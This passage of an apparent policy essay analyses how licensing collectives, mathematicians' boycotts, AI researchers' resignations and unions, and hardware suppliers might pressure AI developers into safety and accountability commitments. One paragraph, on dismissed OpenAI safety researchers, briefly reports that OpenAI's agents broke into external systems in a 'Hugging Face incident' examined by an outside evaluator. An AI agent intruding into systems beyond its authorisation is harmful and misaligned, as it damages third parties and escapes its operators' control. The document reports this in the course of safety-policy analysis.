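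Refusal has a firmer basis in European law, where opt-outs have legal force. Collecting societies can also sue. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the rights of songwriters represented by GEMA, the German music society, because its models had memorised their lyrics.

Britain has no general copyright exception for commercial AI training, but developers can train elsewhere. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that developers will often train where the law is most permissive. In March 2026 the government abandoned its earlier preference for an exception with an opt-out, but it has not chosen a replacement and does not plan to intervene in the licensing market for now.

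Rightsholders wanted licences to be required in all cases. According to the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), 88% of responses through the consultation's online survey supported this, and 3% supported the opt-out plan. These figures don't measure public opinion, because most responses came from rightsholders and the creative industries, and many people used template answers.

### The schemes in late 2026

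The CLA first planned to offer the British licence in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers could begin opting in only in March 2026. Tobitt (2026) reported that month, in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, that the CLA had built the online store of works and begun early discussions with AI companies. The CLA names no licensee on its page about the scheme. PLS represents more than 4,500 publishers, and the authors' society involved in the scheme has over 125,000 members.

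PLS's chief executive, Tom West, told Tobitt that he expects big developers to sign because publishers are closing off the open web, lawsuits make permission more attractive, and AI companies are realising that they need people to keep producing good material. He thinks the collective will be most useful for niche content that developers would struggle to gather from many separate owners. The same kind of scarcity makes small data strikes more promising than mass ones.

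The Internet Licensing Collective has got further and has a paying customer. It began in September 2025 as RSL (Really Simple Licensing), with a standard that lets websites publish licence terms that crawlers can read. Digiday reported that AI companies were not complying with the standard at the time. In November 2026 the collective launched under its new name with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

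Its first licensee is Yahoo, which pays for content that appears in or informs the answers of its AI search engine, Scout. Yahoo pays an undisclosed blanket fee linked to revenue (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The payout rules resemble the second row of the table above, taking account of how much the product uses a publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

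Yahoo is a weak test of whether the collective can get a reluctant buyer to negotiate. RSL Standard's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) shows that Yahoo had supported the RSL standard from the start. Yahoo is also not a frontier developer. Its answer engine, Scout, runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo therefore pays for what Scout retrieves, while Anthropic supplies the model without being a party to the licence.

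SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, has better-known members but a narrower task. The *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Sky News, the *Telegraph* and the BBC announced it in February 2026 to develop industry standards for AI licensing, and it does not sell licences or set prices. By October it had more than 80 members, including the *New York Times*, AFP and *The Economist*, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026). It has also introduced a standard for tracking how AI agents use and cite publishers' content and reporting this to the publishers.

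The Swedish music society Stim launched a voluntary AI licence in September 2025, with the start-up Songfox as its first licensee. The licence requires technology that traces AI-generated music back to the songs that influenced it. Extended licences could cover far more works by including those of non-members, but the law can extend a licence only after a developer has agreed to it.

None of these schemes has announced a frontier developer as a licensee. Large AI companies have preferred direct deals, each of which weakens the collective's position. In November 2026, for example, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine publisher had signed a multi-year agreement.

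The published terms also don't go much beyond payment and the use of the works. The closest they come to a rule about wider conduct is in a separate CLA licence for workplaces, which lets staff put copyright works into AI prompts. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* explains that the licence covers only tools that do not train on those prompts. This could give tool makers a commercial reason to change their practices, but the licence binds the employer, and its purpose is to protect the works. SPUR's tracking standard and Stim's tracing requirement could make developers more open, but only about how they use content.

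Developers' licensing needs are changing too. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming a smaller part of such deals. Sag, who opposes licences for training, accepts a plausible case for them when systems quote or closely paraphrase what they retrieve. Retrieval gives publishers more durable leverage than training does, because a search product needs each day's news as it comes out, whereas a model keeps what it has already learned. But withholding news would mainly damage the search product and would do little to limit a developer's ability to train a more dangerous model.

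### A levy instead of a licence

*Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper Open Future published in November 2026, proposes a European levy because individual licensing will never reach most of the content that developers train on. Any company selling access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue into a single fund, wherever it trained the model. Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders through collective management organisations, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media. The paper does not set the percentage or the size of the shares.

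In return, rightsholders would lose the power to opt publicly available works out of training. They could still put works behind a paywall and license them separately, and the levy would not affect retrieval. But a site owner who wanted to keep a page out of training would have to restrict access for human readers too.

The levy would make developers pay for the content they take, and they could no longer buy off large publishers. But rightsholders would lose most of their legal basis for refusing to supply public text, which may explain some of the levy's appeal to developers. The French company Mistral had called for a content levy earlier in the year, and Open Future consulted it on the proposal. Legislators would have to write any safety conditions into the levy, since rightsholders would have nothing left to withhold.

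### Who gains, and who loses

Payment for AI training may never reach the people who made the works. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper by the law professor Elena Izyumenko, who points out that publishers, record labels and film studios often own the copyright. The human right she examines belongs to authors, so a fee paid to a studio does not necessarily fulfil it, even though politicians defend payment as a human right of creators. She also finds weaknesses in the usual remedies, such as a general levy for culture or a legal right to payment for each creator.

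Open Future proposes a right to payment that creators cannot sign away, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey*, in Publishers Weekly, reports that about 81% of respondents would welcome a collective arrangement, though 72% wanted to keep a right to opt out. A guaranteed share would not settle who can refuse to license a work, however. A novelist who wants to withhold a book until a developer accepts outside testing can do little if the publisher holds the rights and is content with the fee.

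Licensing may also burden researchers and small developers, who can't afford the fees or the lawyers that a frontier developer can. Vincent, Prewitt and Li, who want to spread power more widely, suggest that intermediaries could offer data freely to everyone except market leaders. Open Future would exempt research and the release of open-source models, charging only when someone sells access to them. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the Internet Licensing Collective, told Guaglione that the percentage of revenue the collective charges rises as a licensee grows, so that newcomers can enter the market. These measures would remove much of the burden, but exempting open models would let a developer escape a condition by releasing its model openly, unless the condition applied to exempt users too.

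The objection most relevant to safety is that payment buys off people who might otherwise object. A fee linked to revenue gives publishers a stake in the developer's growth. In the invented example above, if the collective won a safety commitment that kept the search product off the market for three months, the product's owner would lose $50 million in revenue and the collective would lose $2.5 million in fees. Leeds describes his collective as infrastructure for "a thriving AI economy—not a hedge against it", which suggests it has little interest in slowing that economy down.

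Supporters can reply that licences expire, so a standing organisation can make new demands at each renewal. The organisation also has staff, lawyers and records of what the developer used, which unorganised strikers usually lack. If the developer paid a flat fee instead of a share of sales, members would not lose income by slowing those sales. But the managers answer to members who joined to be paid, so before the developer made its offer, they would need a mandate to trade some of that money for safety.

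## The case for boycotts by academic researchers

Academics who boycott an AI developer refuse income from it and cut their other ties with it, whereas members of a licensing collective earn more when the developers they bargain with prosper. Scientists took part in similar boycotts over missile defence in the 1980s and over a South Korean university's weapons laboratory in 2018. In 2026 mathematicians tried a boycott against AI companies, mainly OpenAI.

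### What outside researchers can withhold

A developer that only wants theorems proved now has little need for outside collaborators. OpenAI announced ten results at once, including the construction of a non-sofic group, whose existence had long been an open question. Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student, points out in *Mathematicians need to act* that the results cost roughly $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's public prices.

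Developers still need mathematicians to help people understand a proof if they want others to use the result, though not if they only want publicity. OpenAI's model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said on a podcast that he could not get past the first few pages of the proof, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026).

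AI developers used to find it harder to do without test problems from mathematicians. In the spring of 2025, thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in Berkeley setting problems for an OpenAI model, Scientific American reported. Problems with unpublished solutions are especially useful because a model can't have seen the answers. *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* describes how, for the first First Proof round in February 2026, mathematicians posted encrypted solutions and released the key only after the deadline. By June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second round (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

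Developers can now use the many open problems in the mathematical literature as a free substitute. Nobody can take back a conjecture after publishing it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany et al., 2026) observes that computers can also generate problems and check formal proofs without human help.

Academics' advice and event hosting matter even less to a developer's business. The developer can hire mathematicians to explain how academics publish, and sponsorship usually matters more to a student event than to the sponsor.

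Reputation is the hardest input to replace. A company can pay a famous mathematician to praise its work, but the payment removes the independence that made the praise valuable. The Association for Human Mathematics, which organised the 2026 boycott, argues that AI companies chose mathematics to advertise their products. If so, mathematicians' approval is part of what the companies want. Software can now certify that a proof is correct, so they need that approval mainly on other questions, such as whether a result matters, whose ideas it uses and whether the company behaved decently. The approval is probably still worth far less to a developer than its chips, which limits what mathematicians can gain by withholding it.

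### From the Leiden Declaration to the October boycott

The Leiden Declaration, published on 2 June 2026 by sixteen authors, advises mathematicians to enter outside partnerships only if they respect the discipline's values, to consider who makes the tools they use, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It gives individuals reasons to refuse but doesn't call for a boycott. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, by Harris (2026), one of the sixteen, explains that optimists and pessimists alike worry that company publicity distorts what mathematics is for.

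The first public dispute was over a student event. In August, Caltech students announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would have 40 hours to work on open problems with AI. Anthropic had agreed to give them $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched it. Chu drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), whose signatories called on the organisers to abandon the event. The signatories expected it to produce many unchecked results that other people would have to verify, while the companies took the credit.

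Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Terence Tao of UCLA and Sergei Gukov of Caltech then brought the student organisers and some of the signatories together. As the talks began, OpenAI abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and soon afterwards Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part. The trading firm XTX Markets and a non-profit led by Tao took their place. By the end of September the two sides had agreed on a new format, suggested by a graduate student who had signed the letter, in which teams would look for better proofs of old results.

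Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value a solution mostly for the understanding that comes with it. A rush of solutions that nobody has time to explain could therefore harm the subject even if every one is correct. The medallists did not ask anyone to stop working with the companies.

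The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding on 12 September as a group that anyone can join without a fee. Members publicly pledge not to work for AI companies and not to publish texts generated by AI models. They can also pledge to abstain from using AI in core mathematical activities. On 21 October the Association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had taken this optional pledge, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

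OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead set up their own unpaid, nine-member body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). On 21 September the company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Eight days later the group published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use, then advised them on how to release results if they continued.

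On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. The same day the Association published its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". The Association's communications working group signed the statement. Tao reposted it on his blog as a guest post, but the text does not mention him.

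OpenAI answered its critics mainly by offering money and computing power. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians check, understand and extend AI results. OpenAI pledged $5 million, plus access to models and computing power, and said it hoped to turn AI's progress into deeper human understanding. Anthropic's $5 million includes cash, computing power and access to Claude. The foundation manages the grants, which pay for workshops and conferences, among other things.

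### What the mathematicians won

The Mathathon letter came closest to success. Its signatories wanted the event cancelled and instead got a different event without either developer. But most of the pressure fell on a few undergraduates who cared what other mathematicians thought of them. Quanta Magazine gives no reason for OpenAI's departure. If it was a concession, it was an easy one, because leaving saved the company up to $1 million in credits.

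The medallists' declaration got OpenAI to ask for advice, although its signatories had not refused anything. Martin Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, confirms that the company's approach was a response to the declaration, which by then had nearly 8,000 endorsements. That suggests that OpenAI does care about its standing among mathematicians. What it did with the advice shows how much:

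| What AGMAI asked for on 29 September | What happened |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI published hundreds of results from such a model a week later |
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site |
| Put proofs in computer-checkable form as far as possible | About 42% of the main results came with material for the proof checker Lean |
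| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve | The total attempted, about 4,000, became public |
| Pay for human understanding through existing non-profits | OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons programme |

OpenAI did more about the requests that required little of it than about the one that would have meant giving up a research programme, as the bargaining model predicts. The release is slightly weaker evidence of defiance than the Association suggests, because OpenAI had solved many of the problems before AGMAI asked it to stop, and AGMAI had also advised companies to release any significant results as soon as they responsibly could. But OpenAI did not treat the group's first and most important request as a reason to hold back.

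Evidence that the October boycott won anything is harder to find. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links the company's pledge to the anger among mathematicians. But the Simons programme is close to what AGMAI had recommended in September, and three organisations probably needed more than eight days to arrange it, so it looks more like a response to AGMAI than to the boycott. It may also weaken the boycott, because it pays mathematicians to do the checking and explaining that the Association wants them to withhold from OpenAI.

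The boycott was badly designed for bargaining. The Association's statement included no conditions that OpenAI could meet to bring mathematicians back, and the pledge not to work for AI companies has no end date. The boycott may also have little effect on the companies. About 65% of members have vowed not to use AI in their own research, and people with views that strong were unlikely to collaborate with OpenAI anyway. The Association would have more leverage if it could recruit mathematicians who work with the companies now and would rather continue. But leverage may not be its main purpose, since it also describes its members as striving "not to be complicit", which they can achieve by refusing even if OpenAI never notices.

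### Mathematical practice and AI safety

Almost everything the mathematicians asked for concerns how companies treat mathematics. The Mathathon letter is about unchecked results, corporate influence, misleading publicity and harm to young researchers. The medallists use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between the goals of companies and those of mathematicians, whereas in AI safety the word usually refers to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. These documents contain no request for developers to test their models for dangerous abilities or to delay a release for safety reasons.

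The Leiden Declaration comes closest to addressing AI safety. Alper and colleagues call for much more public oversight of the AI industry, partly because of its role in warfare and mass surveillance. They also want any collaboration with industry to respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about company policy. Promising this would be an accountability commitment that a developer could make fairly easily. If mathematicians made this promise a condition of working with a company, they would be asking for something the company could accept and that would benefit people outside mathematics.

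Some of AGMAI's requests could improve safety by accident. A company that reports its model's failures, its prompts and the cost of each result tells outsiders a good deal about what an unreleased model can do. The request to stop testing could reduce safety, because the company would still have the model and everyone else would know less about its abilities.

A boycott over safety would probably need academics who study AI safety or evaluate models, rather than mathematicians. Mathematicians can damage a company's claim to be advancing mathematics, but regulators and customers who worry about dangerous models are more likely to listen to these specialists. The specialists could keep testing models but refuse to sit on a company's advisory boards, appear in its announcements or endorse its safety claims until it let them publish their findings.

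### Refusing or engaging

Boycotters have two good arguments. The first is that legitimacy is hard to replace, for the reasons given above, and a company that wants to be seen as a partner of science needs scientists to cooperate. The second is that norms can spread beyond the people who first adopt them. The Association has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, and a journal that adopted its rule on AI-generated text would apply it to authors who had never joined. If working for an AI company came to look bad on an academic's record, even people who didn't share the Association's views would have a reason to stay away. The Mathathon letter already warned that taking part could harm students' reputations, which shows how such a norm might work and that it could harm people with little power.

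Chu wants the norm to go further. According to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, she believes mathematicians have a moral obligation to resist AI companies and has called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Mathematicians are far from agreeing on this. One of the Mathathon's organisers told Quanta Magazine that about 2,000 people had signed the letter against it and another 2,000 had applied to take part or judge.

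In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics* (2026), Thomas Sinclair objects that expertise gives mathematicians no right to decide who may pursue a question or how. This objection is strong against a moratorium, which would limit what other people do, but much weaker against the Association's first pledge, since a mathematician who turns down a job at OpenAI doesn't stop anyone else from using a chatbot.

Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration and then joined AGMAI, argues for talking to the companies. Mathematicians had complained about how OpenAI released its results, so he thought they could hardly refuse when the company asked how to do better. He also thought refusing would have let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry went further at a summit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of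 AI* (2026) recommends sustained partnerships with industry that are guided by mathematicians and include AI safety among their aims.

Hairer admits that the companies can ignore the group's advice and will try to use it for publicity. Jerome Buzzi, replying to his post, pointed out that the companies could have hired mathematicians long ago if they had wanted to meet academic standards. The boycotters' main objection to engagement is that it gives a company the legitimacy they are trying to withhold, whether or not the company listens. The Association accused OpenAI of claiming AGMAI's authority in October while ignoring its main request.

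But the advisers' influence depends partly on their being able to refuse. OpenAI sought advice only after thousands of mathematicians had criticised it in public, and the advice would be of little use to the company if it could count on the advisers' approval regardless. AGMAI could use this by announcing its most important requests and saying that its members will resign if a company ignores them. Hairer says that the members have signed nothing that restricts their public statements, apart from the usual confidentiality terms, so they are free to do this.

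## The case for refusing to work at AI companies

AI companies can manage without academic mathematicians, but they need their own researchers to design, train and test each new model. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that bidding between companies in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their top scientists.

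In the bargaining model, scarcity lowers S because the company has few people who could replace a researcher. Competition between developers raises p, since a researcher with a rival offer loses little by leaving. Researchers can also act faster than data strikers, because their work stops on the day they leave. California doesn't enforce most non-compete clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can usually join a competitor within days. Moving to a competitor is slower in Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind held some staff there to non-compete clauses of up to a year.

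A researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is good leverage for winning a commitment from OpenAI, which loses someone whom a competitor gains. But the industry as a whole loses nothing, which is a drawback for anyone whose aim is safety. A researcher who leaves the industry altogether denies their skills to every developer, but gives up far more pay and does less to strengthen their old employer's rivals.

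### Four ways to withhold labour

When someone declines a job, the developer loses only the difference between that person and the next candidate, and it may never find out why somebody didn't apply. An organised pledge, such as the one made by members of the Association for Human Mathematics, at least makes the reason public. There is no good evidence that the mathematicians' pledge has affected hiring, and a developer would be more likely to notice a pledge by people it was trying to recruit. For example, a group of doctoral students in machine learning could agree to turn down any developer that doesn't admit outside testers.

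Resigning is more visible, and people who resign can usually speak more freely than they could as employees, but a researcher can do it only once.

Someone who refuses a particular project keeps their salary and their knowledge of what the company is doing, and can refuse again later. Google employees used this tactic in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. But the company can often give the work to someone else or dismiss the person who refused.

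A joint threat to leave avoids several of these problems. The staff will stay if the company agrees to their demands. And although a company can often replace one engineer, it can't replace several hundred at once.

### The threat that emptied OpenAI's options

AI company employees made their strongest joint threat so far in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

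Almost everything in the bargaining model favoured the staff. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them, so S was close to zero. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, which made the threat easy to believe, so p was close to 1. If V = 100, S = 10 and p = 0.9, the company should accept any demand that costs it less than 81. Reinstating a popular chief executive probably cost it much less than that.

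A safety commitment would be harder to win this way. OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his removal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A commitment that delayed a new model would usually reduce the value of their shares. If it lowered the company's value by 5%, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to welcome the whole staff, and would have less reason to if they were demanding slower development.

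The staff also used their power against a board whose job included holding the chief executive to account. Researchers with leverage don't necessarily use it for safety, and in this case they probably made their company less accountable.

### Influence without an ultimatum

In 2026 researchers seem to have changed OpenAI's political conduct without threatening to quit as a group. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also told her that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California.

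A company's support for an auditing law is closer to an accountability commitment than anything that data strikers, licensing bodies or mathematicians have obtained. It also requires little of the company, because the bill may not pass, and rivals would have to obey the law too if it did.

It's unclear how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash and hoped to shape rules they now considered inevitable. QuitGPT had been campaigning against the donations as well. But one source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, and a critic has little reason to exaggerate the researchers' influence for their benefit.

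### Three resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic in September and said he was leaving the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

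Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there for only four months and left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts warning about AI reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

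Politicians responded too. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulation, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council's speaker asked Coxon to testify while it considered a package of AI bills. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also credits him with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a safety-testing bill, but the evidence for that connection is thin. Coxon named no terms for returning, so Anthropic had no offer to accept. If his resignation makes AI safer, it will probably be through legislation.

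In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes his attempt to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon. He wrote a framework of red lines and oversight rules for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. By his account, Google never evaluated the framework and signed the contract.

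Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, objected to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract in April, she combined sick leave and holiday to stop working for a time, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She resigned in October and published her employment agreement, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life.

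Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that DeepMind is looking to amend that clause in existing contracts. If it does, Liguori will have won something useful for accountability, because other former employees will be able to describe what they saw. It would also be a much smaller concession for Google than giving up a military contract, which she had wanted.

### What a union at DeepMind could bargain over

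Some DeepMind employees want a permanent organisation instead of a series of individual protests. On 12 November 2026, two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied on their behalf to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British tribunal that decides when an employer must recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn gives 1,200.

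The campaign began in February 2025, after Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons development. The organisers want Google to end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, for example if the technology could help governments conduct surveillance or kill civilians indiscriminately. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

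Recent changes to British law have made union recognition easier to win. *Upcoming changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, explains that since April 2026 a union needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, at least 40% of the workers in the group also had to vote for it. If 400 of 1,000 eligible employees voted, a union would now need 201 votes instead of all 400.

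But winning the ballot would not give the unions the right to bargain over projects. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, bargaining through this procedure means negotiating over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to include other matters. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications received from 30 October 2026, repeats the limit. So DeepMind's managers are mostly right when they argue, as Steinhorn reports, that employees can't insist on negotiating over which contracts and technologies they work on.

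The unions could still try to persuade Google to discuss projects voluntarily. For instance, they could accept a smaller pay rise in exchange for a right to refuse military work. They could also threaten a strike, but British law protects strikes only in disputes mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A demand for a contractual right to refuse certain projects probably fits that description better than a demand that Google cancel its Pentagon contract.

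Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, reports that DeepMind's human resources team worries a great deal about losing staff and that the company hasn't laid anyone off in years. That gives the organisers leverage regardless of what the law lets them negotiate. But they would need to know how many colleagues would actually strike or leave over military work, which they can't learn from a union vote.

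### Asking without refusing

Many more employees have signed a request than have refused to work. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow development later. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask for a slowdown now.

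None of the signatories promised to stop work if the government declined. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the request. That support would have been much less likely if the request had included a threat to the companies. In the bargaining model, the statement gives employees no leverage because their companies lose nothing by ignoring it.

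Signing could still help employees organise a refusal later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. An OpenAI employee considering a joint threat now knows that 394 colleagues share at least some of the same concerns. But signing required little sacrifice, so the number is a poor guide to how many would give up their pay.

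### How companies respond

A company can weaken employees' leverage by dismissing some of them before they organise. In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had not refused to work, but in September all three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower development.

In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

 

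An internal OpenAI memo denied that the company had fired three safety researchers for raising concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within the company's norms and did not leak information to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside group investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into external systems in the Hugging Face incident. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he wrote on social media that OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with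 METR, which he considered his job.

Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

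Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either side's account. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company's refusal to give details means other employees can't tell which contacts with outside evaluators could get them fired. That makes organising riskier and so lowers p. The dismissals also show how much the number of people matters, since OpenAI could withstand losing three safety researchers in 2026 but not 700 employees in 2023. Safety researchers may be the most likely to refuse work over safety, but a developer can probably keep building models for longer without them than without the people who run its training.

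Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign even though most of his family's wealth was at stake. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise. As with DeepMind's clause, publicity about one person's departure pressed a company to change a term it could drop with little loss.

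### Whether AI is replacing the people who could refuse

Researchers' leverage will shrink if AI can do their work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude led this work under human supervision, so the estimate doesn't measure how much could continue if the staff left.

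Suppose all the research is worth 100, every part is equally valuable, and managers could supervise Claude if the researchers walked out. With p = 0.6 and Claude doing 1% of the research, the researchers could win any commitment costing less than 59.4. That limit would fall to 44.4 if Claude did 26%, and to 6 if it did 90%.

This probably overstates the loss of leverage so far. The parts of a research project depend on one another, so an experiment that Claude can run is of little use if nobody is left to choose the question or judge the result. Automation can also make losing a researcher more damaging. If ten people with AI can do what forty did before, each departure removes four times as much work, and ten people can organise more easily than forty. But the company may be able to rehire some of the other thirty to replace those who leave.

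People also supply credibility. Hubinger's support for Coxon carried weight because he leads the work he was describing, and Claude could not have replaced him as a witness. But automation could weaken this influence too, by leaving fewer people who know what happens inside the companies.

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that researchers should unionise now, before companies can claim that automation has made them replaceable. They may not have long, since Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. DeepMind's organisers expect to wait months for a ballot that would entitle them to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays.

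## The case for conditions set by chip, cloud, power and land suppliers

Automating AI research may make researchers easier to replace, but it increases developers' need for chips to run the systems that do the research. Suppliers of computing power could therefore gain leverage as employees lose it. They can also coordinate more easily than site owners or academics, since a handful of companies control several stages of the supply chain. But they mostly lack a reason to refuse developers, who are among their best customers.

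### The narrow points in the supply chain

The supply chain runs from ASML's lithography machines through TSMC's factories to the chip designers, and then to the cloud companies. TSMC makes chips for AMD, Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Those chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Power also depends on a few companies, since GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the large gas turbines that new power stations need.

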